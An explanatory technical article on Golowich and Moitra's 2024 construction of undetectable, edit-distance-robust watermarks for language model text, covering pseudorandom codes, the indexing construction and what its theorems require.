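# Golowich and Moitra's edit-distance-robust watermarks for language models

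## Undetectable watermarks and pseudorandom codes before June 2024

A watermark for a language model is a hidden statistical signal in the model's text that a detector can find with a secret key. It lets a teacher, a platform or the model's developer establish that a text came from the model. In June 2024 Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra of MIT gave the first watermark proven both to be undetectable, meaning that no efficient test can tell marked text from ordinary output without the key, and to survive an adversary who inserts, deletes and replaces a constant fraction of the text. The work is purely theoretical. The first preprint was titled *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks for Language Models*, and the revised version is *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2025). Much of what the work builds on dates from the year before the first preprint,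 when cryptographers defined undetectable watermarks and worked out how an error-correcting code could carry one.

### Sampling with a secret key

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a unit such as a word or part of a word. The set of all tokens is called the alphabet, and GPT-4's contains about 100,000. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the alphabet. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. This process repeats until the program draws a special token that ends the response. The program uses random numbers to make each draw. If it takes those numbers from a secret key, it can still draw tokens with the model's probabilities while making the text as a whole correlate with the key.

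*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a simple case in which the alphabet is only 0 and 1. This loses no generality, since any token can be encoded as a string of bits, about 17 for GPT-4. The key is a list of numbers u₁, u₂, … drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the model gives the next bit probability p of being 1, the program emits 1 when u ≤ p and 0 otherwise, so a 1 comes up with probability exactly p. The detector knows the key but neither the prompt nor the probabilities. It scores each 1 as ln(1/u) and each 0 as ln(1/(1 − u)). The score averages 1 per bit on unrelated text and 1 + ln 2 · H on watermarked text, where H is the entropy of the draw, its unpredictability in bits. For a fair coin toss, H = 1 and the average score is about 1.69. When the model is certain of a bit, H = 0 and the bit contributes no signal under any scheme, because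 only one output is possible.

### Three algorithms and three demands

Golowich and Moitra define a watermarking scheme as three efficient algorithms. Setup draws a secret key whose size depends on a security parameter λ, and a larger λ means a stronger guarantee. Wat uses the model and the key to generate text. Detect takes the key and a text, and outputs whether the text is watermarked, without access to the model.

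The scheme is undetectable if no efficient algorithm lacking the key can tell Wat from the original model. Formally, suppose a program runs in time polynomial in λ, queries one of the two as often as it likes, and outputs a single bit. The probability that it outputs 1 may differ between the two cases only by a negligible amount, meaning one that falls below 1/λᶜ for every constant c once λ is large enough. Soundness limits false alarms, such as flagging an essay that a student wrote without the model. It requires that, for any fixed text written without the key, the probability over the choice of key that Detect answers yes is negligible.

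The remaining requirement is robustness to edits. An edit is one insertion, deletion or substitution of a token, and the edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. Detect should still detect the watermark, except with negligible probability, after an adversary makes edits totaling some constant fraction of the text's length, provided the original text had enough entropy.

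Undetectability is a strict standard, and Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, concede that a watermark might not need it if the text remained good enough despite visible changes. They argue for it because nobody can check quality across every use of a model. An undetectable watermark cannot noticeably lower any efficiently computable measure of quality, since the drop would itself be a way of detecting the watermark. Golowich and Moitra justify the goal of surviving a constant fraction of edits by pointing out that replacing 5 per cent of the words with synonyms takes little effort, and that an honest copy editor may well change as much. Christ and colleagues proved, however, that a user who can dictate the opening of the model's response can remove any undetectable watermark with one query for each token of text, so a robustness theorem for such a watermark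 can protect only against an adversary with limited means.

### Distortion-free is weaker than undetectable

Early schemes by Scott Aaronson and by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues favoured certain tokens at each step according to a hash of the few preceding tokens. The same context therefore always favours the same continuations, which makes the bias detectable. A longer window of context hides the bias better but makes the watermark more fragile, since changing any token in the window disrupts the signal at the token that follows it. According to Christ and Gunn, a watermark with a window of ℓ bits tolerates an error rate of roughly 1/ℓ and shows correlations after about 2^(ℓ/2) samples. Tolerating a constant error rate thus requires a window of constant length, and a constant number of samples then reveals the watermark.

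Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, removed the hash used in earlier schemes. The provider and the detector instead share one long random sequence as the key, and each response starts at a random point in it. The detector searches for the stretch of the sequence that best aligns with the text. The scheme is distortion-free: a single response, averaged over the choice of key, has exactly the distribution of the original model.

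The definition of distortion-free covers only the distribution of a single response. Golowich and Moitra illustrate this with a model that outputs n uniformly random bits and a scheme that draws an n-bit key and returns the key itself on every call. The scheme counts as distortion-free because the first response is uniformly random, but the second response is the same string, so anyone who asks twice will notice. The scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues also repeats responses, though less often. Its sequence of N numbers has N possible starting points, so it can give at most N different responses to a given prompt. A repeat is likely after about √N calls, which is around a hundred for N = 10,000.

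A longer sequence postpones the repeats, but the detector has to search all of it, so the computation needed for detection grows in proportion to N. Kuditipudi and colleagues need N to grow faster than mT² to keep T responses of m tokens each nearly free of distortion. They report that the correlations between responses were not noticeable in practice. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, still give limited diversity and computationally intensive detection as the drawbacks of a distortion-free, edit-robust scheme.

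On edits, the 2023 scheme comes close to a constant fraction without reaching it. If the adversary only substitutes tokens, the proof allows for the loss of most of them. For insertions and deletions, the detector scores alignments with a penalty γ for each inserted or deleted token. The resulting bound on the chance that a fresh random key fits the text as well as the true one contains two competing factors:

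(2k)^(k/(4γ − 1)) · exp(−c·k·(a − γε)²/2)

Here k is the length of the block under comparison, ε is the share of edits, a is a measure of how unpredictable the text is, and c is a constant. The first factor reflects the many ways a block can be misaligned. For the second factor to outweigh it, γ has to grow like log k. But the second factor helps only while γε stays below a, so ε must shrink like 1/log k. Since k must grow for the error probability to vanish, the tolerated share of edits slowly falls towards zero.

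This is a limit on the proof, and Kuditipudi and colleagues say that their analysis is not tight. In their experiments with OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, 35 tokens were enough to detect the watermark at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, even after random edits to 40–50 per cent of the tokens. However, an adversary could choose its edits instead of making them at random.

### Undetectable, if long stretches stay intact

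Christ and colleagues introduced undetectability in June 2023, along with the first scheme to achieve it. The list of numbers u₁, u₂, … can be used for only one response, because a second response generated from the same list would correlate with the first. They therefore needed fresh numbers for every response, and the detector had to be able to reconstruct those numbers.

Their solution is to derive the seed from the text itself. Wat first samples with true randomness and adds up the empirical entropy of the tokens, which is −log of the probability that the model gave to them. Once the total reaches λ, these opening tokens are so unpredictable that no other response will plausibly share them. Wat then feeds the opening and the position of each later token into a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. These outputs replace the u's. The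 detector tries every possible opening and checks whether the rest of the text then scores unusually high. A refined version starts a new seed whenever enough fresh entropy has built up, so an excerpt is enough for detection.

The weakness is the seed, which the detector must recover exactly. Changing one token in it alters every number that follows. If a seed takes 100 tokens and an editor changes each token with probability 5 per cent, the seed survives with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, and a higher security parameter requires a longer seed. In the conference version of *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024) acknowledge that detection depends on a long enough consecutive stretch remaining intact, and leave open what kinds of editing an undetectable watermark could withstand.

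### Pseudorandom codes

Christ and Gunn took up that problem by introducing pseudorandom codes. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it from a damaged copy. A pseudorandom code is a keyed error-correcting code whose codewords look uniformly random to anyone without the key. It also consists of three algorithms, for drawing a key, encoding and decoding. It must also be sound, meaning that a fixed string unrelated to the key decodes to "no message", except with negligible probability. A watermark needs only one message, "marked", so a code with a single message, called a zero-bit code, is enough.

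Redundancy gives a code structure, but a pseudorandom code cannot have any structure that an outsider can find. Christ and Gunn reconcile redundancy with pseudorandomness by using secret parity checks. A parity check is a small set of positions in a string of n bits, and the string satisfies the check if the bits at those positions contain an even number of 1s.

1. Setup draws r secret checks at random, each on t positions, where t is about log n. It then draws a random matrix G whose columns satisfy all the checks. Any sum of those columns, with bits added modulo 2, satisfies them too.
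2. To encode, the algorithm adds up a random selection of the columns, flips each bit of the result with some fixed probability, and adds a fixed random string z that belongs to the key.
3. To decode, the algorithm removes z and counts the checks that fail. A string unrelated to the key fails about half of them. The decoder reports a codeword if the failures number fewer than (1/2 − r^(−1/4))·r.

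The random flips in the second step make the sums indistinguishable from random strings, even to someone who knows G, under a standard assumption called learning parity with noise. Christ and Gunn also need G itself to look random, which requires either a further assumption or a stronger form of this one. The string z is needed for soundness, because without it a string of all zeros would pass every check under every key.

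Detection survives heavy noise because each check reads few bits. If every bit flips independently with probability 1/2 − ε, a check on t bits fails with probability 1/2 − (2ε)ᵗ/2. For checks on five bits and a noise rate of 10 per cent, this is about 34 per cent. With 10,000 checks, the decoder reports a codeword if fewer than 40 per cent fail, so it detects this one. The construction uses checks of size log n because larger checks weaken the signal quickly, while an attacker could find checks of constant size by brute force. The code tolerates any constant share of changed bits below one half. A binary pseudorandom code of this kind can be called a "substitution code", since the errors it handles are substitutions.

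Wat embeds a codeword x in the text by using its bits to guide the sampling. Suppose again that the model writes bits and gives the next one probability p of being 1. If p is at most 1/2, Wat emits 1 with probability 2p when the codeword's bit is 1, and never when it is 0. If p is above 1/2, the same rule applies with 0 and 1 swapped. With p = 0.3, a codeword bit of 1 yields a 1 with probability 0.6, and a codeword bit of 0 always yields a 0. Codeword bits look like fair coin tosses, so the overall probability of emitting a 1 is still 0.3. The emitted bit agrees with the codeword 80 per cent of the time in this example, always when p = 1/2, and only half the time when p is 0 or 1.

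The text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword, and Detect runs the decoder on it. Every response gets a fresh codeword, so responses show no visible correlation, and detection takes no more computation as the number of responses grows. Christ and Gunn state that this watermark is robust to random substitutions. Golowich and Moitra note that a simple change to the proof extends this to a constant fraction of adversarial substitutions.

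### Why deletions are harder

Parity checks refer to bits by position, and a deletion shifts every later bit. The table uses the string 10110010 and four checks that it satisfies. In the last row, the second bit is deleted and a 0 is added at the end to restore the length.

| String | Positions 1, 3, 6 | Positions 2, 4, 7 | Positions 4, 5, 7 | Positions 1, 3, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 10110010 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
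| Second bit flipped: 11110010 | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Second bit deleted: 11100100 | fails | fails | passes | passes |

The flip breaks only the check that reads the second bit. After the deletion, half the checks fail, the same rate as for a string unrelated to the key. In a long codeword, a deletion near the beginning has this effect on nearly all the checks. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* that an edit can corrupt a check without touching any of the positions it reads.

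Christ and Gunn partly addressed deletions with the majority code, which replaces each bit of a substitution codeword with a block of T random bits whose majority equals the original bit. If the original bits look random, so does the longer string. To decode, they divide the received string into as many equal blocks as the codeword had bits and take the majority of each. Deletions at random places are spread about evenly across the blocks, so the new boundaries fall near the old ones and most blocks keep enough of their own bits. The recovered string then matches the original codeword in noticeably more than half of its positions, and the substitution code can handle the remaining errors.

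In a random block of T bits, one value outnumbers the other by only about √T, or roughly 100 in a block of 10,000. An adversary can therefore overturn the majority by changing about fifty well-chosen bits, half a per cent of the block. An adversary can also concentrate deletions in one part of the text, which shifts the block boundaries elsewhere. The proof therefore covers only deletions that affect each bit independently with a fixed probability.

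The model itself can do similar damage. The text is a noisy copy of the codeword before anyone edits it, and the noise affects far more than √T bits in each block. Noise that affects each bit independently and at the same rate does no harm, because it affects both bit values equally, but other noise can overwhelm the small surplus. For their result on deletions, Christ and Gunn therefore assume that the model acts on the codeword like a binary symmetric channel, which flips each bit independently with the same fixed probability. They interpret this as text that has high entropy and does not repeat words too often.

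Golowich and Moitra object that decades of linguistics contradict the assumption, since earlier words strongly influence later ones. In *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) use a version of the assumption but also call it rather unrealistic, because it requires uncorrelated tokens of consistently high entropy and natural language tends towards the opposite.

The standard way to recover lost positions in coding theory is a synchronization string. The encoder attaches an auxiliary symbol from a fixed string to each message symbol, and the decoder uses these to work out where each surviving symbol belongs. This works very well for ordinary codes, but in a pseudorandom code the same auxiliary symbols would appear in the same places in every codeword, and anyone who compared two codewords would see them. A fresh random string for each codeword would also allow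 alignment, but, as Huang and colleagues explain, the encoder would have to send that string to the decoder through the same edits, which already requires an edit-robust pseudorandom code. Golowich and Moitra avoided this problem by having each symbol indicate a position in a hidden codeword.

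## June 2024: a code that survives insertions and deletions

Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks for Language Models*, divide the problem into three parts. They build a binary substitution code from an assumption they consider weaker than Christ and Gunn's, convert any binary substitution code into a code over a larger alphabet that also survives insertions and deletions, and embed that code in a language model's output. The parts are independent, so Christ and Gunn's parity-check code could replace the new substitution code, but the scheme would then need Christ and Gunn's assumptions. They presented the work under the same title at NeurIPS later that year. The word "indexing" in the title of the May 2025 revision refers to the second part, in which each symbol of the larger-alphabet code is the number of a position in a hidden binary codeword.

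### A substitution code built on a secret function

The new substitution code uses a secret function F that takes d bits and returns one. The output depends on only k of the input bits, where k is at most log d, and the key determines which k bits these are and how F combines them. In a toy example with d = 4, F returns the parity of the second and fourth bits. The input 0110 gives 1, so the encoder writes 0110 followed by 1. A reader who knows F can check that the last bit matches the first four, but the five bits look random to anyone else.

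1. Setup draws the secret function F, a random string z as long as the codeword, and a random reordering of the codeword's positions.
2. To encode, the algorithm draws m random inputs of d bits each and applies F to every one. It flips each result with a fixed probability q below 1/2, and writes each input followed by its result. It then appends random padding, adds z modulo 2 as a mask, and shuffles the bits with the secret reordering.
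3. To decode, the algorithm undoes the shuffle and the mask, discards the padding, and recomputes F on each input. It counts the pairs in which the recomputed result matches the received one, and reports a codeword if the count exceeds m/2 + ln(m)·√m.

A string unrelated to the key matches in about half the pairs, with a standard deviation of √m/2. The threshold is 2 ln(m) standard deviations above half, so false alarms have negligible probability.

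Without the mask and the shuffle, an adversary could target the results. With d = 1,024, the results make up fewer than 0.1 per cent of the bits, yet flipping all of them would turn every match into a mismatch. The shuffle hides the positions of the results and of the input bits that F reads. The mask protects against an adversary who chooses which bits to change by their values, for instance by changing every 1 to a 0. Since z is random, the masked codeword is a random string whatever the pairs contain, so the adversary's choices cannot depend on the pairs.

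When the decoder undoes the shuffle, the changed positions land at random among the pairs. Whether a pair matches depends only on the k input bits that F reads and the result, k + 1 bits in all. These bits are a small random sample from a very long codeword, so if the adversary has flipped a share p of its bits, each bit in the sample is flipped with probability p, almost independently of the rest. Golowich and Moitra bound the error from treating these flips as independent by 2(k + 1)/√(N − k − 1), where N is the length of the codeword including padding. The padding also keeps different pairs nearly independent, which is needed in the proof to show that the count stays close to its average. The argument assumes that the adversary's method of choosing changes does not depend on the key.

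### The assumption

Someone without the key sees only random inputs and the noisy results of F. If the results look random, so does the codeword. Golowich and Moitra therefore assume that local weak pseudorandom functions exist. "Weak" means that an adversary sees results only on random inputs, and "local" means that F depends on at most log d bits of its input.

A local function could not be pseudorandom if an adversary could choose the inputs, since flipping one input bit at a time would reveal which bits matter. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, a 2025 survey, gives the running times for learning a function that depends on k of d bits. With chosen inputs, the running time is polynomial in d and 2ᵏ, which is polynomial in d alone when k = log d. With random inputs, the fastest known method takes about d^(0.6k) steps, which is more than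 any polynomial in d for the same k.

The main example of a suitable function is sparse noisy parity. F returns the parity of log d secret bits, and the encoder flips each result with probability 1/3. Without the flips, an adversary could find the secret bits by solving linear equations. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), no algorithm known at the time could learn a noisy parity of k bits in d^(o(k)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than k. Golowich and Moitra also give a candidate that needs no noise, in which F adds the majority of one secret set of bits to the parity of another, modulo 2.

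Golowich and Moitra call their assumption weaker than Christ and Gunn's because of the kind of cryptography each is known to yield. Christ and Gunn assume either that learning parity with noise is hard even for an adversary with 2^(O(√n)) steps, or that both this problem and planted XOR are hard for polynomial-time adversaries. Planted XOR is the problem of telling a random binary matrix from one in which about log n rows have been made to add up to zero. Golowich and Moitra point out that these assumptions yield public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can read it. Local weak pseudorandom functions are known to yield only secret-key cryptography, which generally requires weaker assumptions.

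This comparison is qualitative, and Golowich and Moitra know of no formal separation between the assumptions. In *New constructions of pseudorandom codes*, Ghentiyala and Guruswami (2024) agree that Christ and Gunn's assumptions are relatively strong, and consider planted XOR the more vulnerable part because it is relatively new. They credit Golowich and Moitra with weakening the requirement for secret-key codes. Christ and Gunn's code also has a public-key version, in which anyone can produce codewords but only the key holder can detect them. The new substitution code has no public-key version because encoding requires F.

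### How long the codeword has to be

Under this assumption, Golowich and Moitra prove in Theorem 3.2 that the substitution code survives any constant share p of adversarial bit changes below one half. The proof depends on how often a pair still matches after the changes. Parity is the worst case, because flipping any one of the bits it reads reverses the result. Using Fourier analysis, they show that for any function of k bits the probability of a match is at least about

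1/2 + (1 − 2q)·(1 − 2p)^(k + 1)/2

I calculated the following figures from this bound. Suppose that d = 1,024, F reads 10 bits, an adversary flips a quarter of the codeword, and the encoder adds no noise. A pair then matches with probability of about 1/2 + 1/4096, or 50.02 per cent. Among m pairs, the expected number of matches exceeds m/2 by m/4096, and the standard deviation is √m/2. The excess equals one standard deviation at about 4.2 million pairs. Each pair has 1,025 bits, so even a signal of one standard deviation requires about 4.3 billion bits.

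Reliable detection takes far more pairs, because the expected count reaches the decoder's threshold only at about 8.8 billion. The padding in the proof then makes the codeword roughly 3,000 times longer. If the encoder flips a third of the results, as in the sparse parity example, the surplus shrinks to a third, and getting the same signal takes nine times as many pairs.

These lengths are still polynomial in d, as the theorem requires. With a quarter of the bits flipped and k = log d, the surplus per pair is 1/(4d), and the number of pairs needed to detect it grows roughly with d². If F read a constant fraction of its input, the surplus would shrink exponentially. So, as Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, the number of bits F reads involves the same trade-off between signal and secrecy as the size of Christ and Gunn's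 parity checks.

### Sending positions instead of bits

The substitution code still needs every bit in its place, so one deletion near the start can ruin it, just as it ruins a set of parity checks. Golowich and Moitra avoid this problem by transmitting the positions of the 1s in the codeword. The decoder writes a 1 at every position it receives and a 0 everywhere else, then passes the result to the substitution decoder. They note that some earlier codes for insertions and deletions already use this kind of indexing implicitly. In a pseudorandom code, the list of positions must also look random.

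A plain list of the 1s would not look random, even in random order, because it would never repeat a position. The encoder instead starts with random symbols and adjusts them to fit the codeword:

1. It draws ln(2)·n positions at random, rounded up, with repeats allowed. Here n is the length of the binary codeword.
2. It compares the draws with the codeword. Some of the drawn positions contain a 0, and some of the 1s are missing from the draws.
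3. It pairs unwanted positions with missing ones at random until either group runs out, and replaces every occurrence of each unwanted position with its partner.

Take n = 8 and the codeword 10110010, which has 1s at positions 1, 3, 4 and 7. The encoder needs six symbols, since ln(2)·8 is about 5.5. Suppose it draws 3, 5, 3, 1, 7, 2. Positions 5 and 2 are unwanted, and position 4 is missing. The encoder picks one of the unwanted positions at random, say 5, and replaces it with 4, so the output is 3, 4, 3, 1, 7, 2. The 2 remains because no missing position is left to replace it, so the decoder will write an incorrect 1 at position 2.

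| What happens to the symbols | Symbols received | Decoded string | Wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3, 4, 3, 1, 7, 2 | 11110010 | 1 |
| Delete the first 3 | 4, 3, 1, 7, 2 | 11110010 | 1 |
| Delete the 4 | 3, 3, 1, 7, 2 | 11100010 | 2 |
| Delete the 2 | 3, 4, 3, 1, 7 | 10110010 | 0 |
| Insert an 8 | 3, 8, 4, 3, 1, 7, 2 | 11110011 | 2 |
| Replace the 4 with a 6 | 3, 6, 3, 1, 7, 2 | 11100110 | 3 |

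A deletion or insertion changes at most one decoded bit, and a substitution changes at most two. Each symbol encodes its own position, so the surviving symbols keep their meaning, and rearranging the whole block would not change any decoded bits.

The factor ln(2) makes the draws cover about as many positions as the codeword has 1s. The probability that all m draws miss a given position is (1 − 1/n)ᵐ, or about e^(−m/n), which equals 1/2 when m = ln(2)·n. The draws therefore cover about half of the positions, and a codeword that looks random has 1s in about half of its positions too. The unwanted and missing positions nearly cancel out, leaving on the order of √n wrong bits. A codeword of a million bits typically has several hundred wrong bits, well within what the substitution code can correct.

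If the binary codeword is uniformly random, the output after the replacements is still exactly uniform over all strings of m positions. Each replacement introduces a position that was not among the draws, so the output keeps the same pattern of repeats as the random draws. In the example, one symbol appears twice and four appear once, both before and after. A random codeword and random draws are symmetric across positions, so any two strings with the same pattern are equally likely. A real codeword is indistinguishable from a uniformly random string, and so the output is also indistinguishable from random, because an algorithm that could recognise the indexing code could be used to recognise the substitution code.

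### Several names for each position

In the simplest robustness argument, an adversary who replaces a share p of the symbols changes at most a share 2p of the decoded bits. The substitution code tolerates any constant share of wrong bits below one half, so p has to stay below one quarter. Because the block has only about 0.69n symbols, a tighter count raises this limit to about 36 per cent. The limit cannot go higher, because the adversary can see which positions appear in the block and replace symbols that appear once with positions that do not appear at all. Each replacement changes two bits, so n/4 of them make half of the decoded bits wrong.

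This is too little for a watermark, because the language model itself replaces many of the code's symbols before any adversary acts. Golowich and Moitra therefore give each position ρ different names. The alphabet has ρn symbols, and a secret random table assigns exactly ρ of them to each position. With n = 8 and ρ = 3, for example, position 4 might have the names 2, 11 and 19. Each time the encoder sends a 4, it picks one of the three at random. The decoder uses the table to turn names back into positions and proceeds as before. The output remains uniform because every position has the same number of names.

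A secret table would not be enough if each position had only one name. A name missing from the block would then belong to a position missing from the block, and the adversary could make the same replacements without knowing which positions they affected. With many names per position, a missing name reveals almost nothing, because its position may be present under another name. For ρ = 100, the probability that the position is also missing is about 50.3 per cent. A newly inserted name is therefore almost as likely to match a 1 that is already there as to add a wrong 1.

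For large ρ, replacing a share e of the names with new ones changes about 1 − 2^(−e) of the decoded bits. Replacing half the names changes about 29 per cent of the bits, and replacing 90 per cent changes about 46 per cent. The share of changed bits reaches one half only when the adversary replaces every name. Golowich and Moitra prove a version of this in Lemma 4.2. In its detailed form, if at least pn distinct names survive, then at most n·(1/2 − p/5 + 23ε) bits change, except with negligible probability. Increasing ρ can make the error term ε small, and the bound covers insertions and deletions as well as substitutions.

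Theorem 4.1 combines these results. If the substitution code survives changes to a fraction 1/2 − p₀ of its bits, the indexing code survives an edit fraction of 1 − C·p₀ for some constant C, provided that ρ is at least a constant divided by p₀. Since p₀ can be any sufficiently small constant, this edit fraction can be any constant below one. Soundness carries over because the indexing decoder reports a codeword only when the substitution decoder does.

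High tolerance makes the codewords extremely long. The proof takes C to be at least 300, so tolerating a 90 per cent edit rate requires a substitution code that still works when about 49.97 per cent of its bits are changed. Even at a more favourable 46 per cent, a function that reads ten bits would need more than 10²⁵ pairs for a signal of one standard deviation.

The other drawback is the size of the alphabet, which has ρn symbols and so grows with the length of the binary codeword. In the example with a quarter of the bits flipped, n was already above 4 billion, while GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens. A growing alphabet also makes a code considerably easier to design. Ghentiyala and Guruswami show that it makes a constant share of substitutions easy to handle using only one-way functions, the minimal assumption in cryptography. Over a binary alphabet, the same tolerance seems to require much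 stronger assumptions.

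## June 2024: from the code to a watermark, and what the theorem requires

An indexing codeword is a random-looking list of symbols that a watermark must carry inside readable text. The codeword will often specify a token to which the model gives almost no probability. Algorithm 3 of Golowich and Moitra handles this for any pseudorandom code over a large alphabet. It departs from the codeword most of the time to follow the model's probabilities, and relies on the code to tolerate the resulting errors.

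### Writing a codeword into text

The algorithm works with two alphabets. The code has S symbols, and the model has V tokens, where V is much larger than S.

1. Setup draws a key for the code and a random function, called the hash, that assigns one of the S code symbols to every token. Both are part of the secret key.
2. Wat draws a fresh codeword. Before each token, it runs the model and adds up the probabilities of all the tokens assigned to each code symbol. This gives every code symbol a total probability P.
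3. Wat keeps the codeword's next symbol with probability S·P, or with certainty if S·P exceeds 1. If it rejects the symbol, it draws a replacement from the symbols whose P is above 1/S, in proportion to the excess.
4. Wat draws a token from those assigned to the chosen symbol, in proportion to the model's probabilities. When the codeword runs out, it starts another.

Detect applies the hash to every token and runs the code's decoder on each stretch of the text that is no longer than a codeword. It has to try them all because the codewords' starting positions and any shifts caused by edits are unknown. If any stretch decodes, it reports a watermark. The number of attempts is polynomial in the security parameter and each has a negligible chance of a false alarm, so the total chance is negligible too.

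With two symbols, the third step is Christ and Gunn's rule for bits. The table shows one step with four symbols, to which the model gives total probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Each symbol appears in the codeword a quarter of the time.

| Symbol | Model's probability | Chance that Wat keeps it | Output from kept symbols | Output from replacements | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
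| W | 0.50 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| X | 0.30 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.15 | 60% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Z | 0.05 | 20% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| All | 1.00 | 70% on average | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Wat keeps the codeword's symbol 70 per cent of the time. The other 30 per cent of the time, it replaces the symbol with W or X, whose probabilities exceed a quarter by 0.25 and 0.05, so W receives five sixths of the replacements and X one sixth. Each symbol then comes up exactly as often as the model alone would produce it. The last step preserves the probabilities of individual tokens as well. If W stands for two tokens with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, Wat picks the more likely token four times as often as the other.

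Undetectability follows from the pseudorandomness of the code. If the codewords were truly random strings, the output of Wat would have exactly the model's distribution, over any number of responses. If an efficient algorithm could distinguish Wat's output from the model's, it could therefore also distinguish codewords from random strings. The test would be to draw a hash, run Wat on the strings and give the resulting text to the algorithm. This would break the pseudorandomness of the code. The argument holds for any fixed hash, and the randomness of the hash matters only for robustness.

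### Why the tokens need a hash

Without the hash, each token would be its own code symbol, which fails when the model favours a small set of tokens. Suppose a model with 10,000 tokens always chooses evenly among the same 100. Its text is still hard to predict, with half the maximum entropy for that alphabet, but only 1 per cent of the codeword's symbols fall among the 100 tokens, so Wat must replace the other 99 per cent. In general, if the model chooses evenly among V^a of its V tokens, for some a below 1, the surviving share is V^(a − 1). This share shrinks towards zero as the alphabet grows, but every code in the construction needs some constant share of its symbols to survive.

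A random hash spreads the favoured tokens over the code's alphabet. If the hash assigns the 10,000 tokens to ten symbols, each symbol gets about ten of the 100 favoured tokens. The symbols' total probabilities are then nearly equal, and about 88 per cent of the codeword survives on average.

The spreading works only if there are many more favoured tokens than code symbols, so V must be much larger than S. The proof sets aside the most probable tokens. If a draw has at least a fraction α of the maximum entropy, each remaining token has a probability of at most V^(−α/2). These small probabilities cover the code's alphabet evenly if V^(α/2) is at least 8S/α, so V must be at least (8S/α)^(2/α).

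### What the theorems state

Theorem 5.1 turns a code into a watermark. It has two parameters, a constant α between 0 and 1 and the share p of tokens that an editor may change. Let B be the length of a codeword. The theorem makes three assumptions about the code and the model:

- S is at least B.
- V is at least (8S/α)^(2/α).
- The code survives edits to a share 1 − α/8 + 3p/α of its symbols.

The watermark is then sound and undetectable. Detect also finds it, except with negligible probability, after edits to a share p of any stretch of ℓ tokens whose empirical entropy is at least

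(8B + 6αℓ)·ln V

A token's average entropy is at most ln V, which it reaches when all tokens are equally likely. The entropy rate is the average entropy per token divided by this maximum. For a long text, the condition amounts to an entropy rate slightly above 6α. The guarantee covers whole responses and also excerpts that have enough entropy. The editor's method must be an efficient algorithm and, as Golowich and Moitra specify in the NeurIPS version, must not depend on the secret key.

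Theorem 5.2, the main theorem, applies this result to the indexing code. If local weak pseudorandom functions exist, then for every constant α there is a sound and undetectable watermark that survives edits to a share cα² of the tokens. The proof takes c to be 1/48. With d as the input length of the secret function, the two size requirements become

- an alphabet of at least d^(C₂·(1/α)·log(1/α)) tokens, and
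- an empirical entropy of at least (6αℓ + 8·d^(C₁·log(1/α)))·ln V,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. For a fixed α both are polynomials in d. Their exponents grow as α shrinks, however, so less random text requires a much larger alphabet and longer codewords.

### The error budget

The code has to tolerate changes made by both the model and later editing, and the model causes most of them. When a draw has entropy H and the alphabet is large enough, the proof guarantees that the codeword's symbol survives with probability at least H/(4 ln V), a quarter of the draw's entropy rate. After allowing for chance and for tokens with too little entropy to count, at least α/8 of the symbols survive in any codeword whose stretch of text has an entropy rate above 4α. For α = 0.1, the model may therefore replace up to 98.75 per cent of a codeword before anyone edits the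 text. The indexing code was designed to withstand edit rates this close to one.

The damage that edits do depends on where they fall. Suppose that a text contains 100 codewords and α is 0.1, with all the entropy in ten of the codewords. The other 90 are predictable passages that carry no signal. An editor who may change 0.1 per cent of the text can make every edit in the ten useful codewords, which raises the rate there to 1 per cent. In general, an editor who changes a share p of the text can change a share p/α of the useful codewords. The theorem has 3p/α because the stretch under examination may begin and end in the middle of a codeword.

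The editor's damage, 3p/α, must therefore stay below the share that the model leaves intact, α/8, so p < α²/24. One factor of α comes from the symbols lost to the model and the other from the concentration of edits. The limit in Theorem 5.2 is half this bound, α²/48.

In general, no watermark could withstand edits to more than a share of about α of the tokens. If only that share of the tokens has any entropy, an editor can replace them all with one fixed token and leave nothing random in the text. For α = 0.1, this limit is about 10 per cent, while α²/24 is about 0.04 per cent.

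### What the constants demand

The following figures are calculated from the bounds in Theorem 5.1. Golowich and Moitra did not optimise the constants, so the scheme may perform better than the theorem guarantees.

The entropy rate must exceed 6α and cannot average more than 1, so α must be below 1/6. This keeps the tolerated share of edits below 1/864, or about 0.12 per cent, even for text in which every token is equally likely. The 5 per cent synonym attack that motivated Golowich and Moitra makes about 43 times as many edits. Converting tokens into text and back may also use up some of the allowance, because it does not always recover the same tokens and any differences count as edits in the proof.

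The alphabet is a larger obstacle. Even a code with only two symbols (S = 2) would, with α = 1/6, require a vocabulary of 96¹² tokens, or about 6 × 10²³, while GPT-4's has about 100,000. Two is the smallest number of symbols a code can have, and the theorem needs far more, at least as many as a codeword has positions.

Real text has much less entropy than the maximum. Christ and colleagues, in their 2025 work on permuted puzzles, estimate about one bit per word. If each word is a token and the alphabet has 131,072 tokens, the maximum is 17 bits per token, so the entropy rate is 1/17 and α must be below 1/102.

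| Entropy rate of the text | α must be below | Share of edits must be below | Tokens needed for a two-symbol code |
|---|---|---|---|
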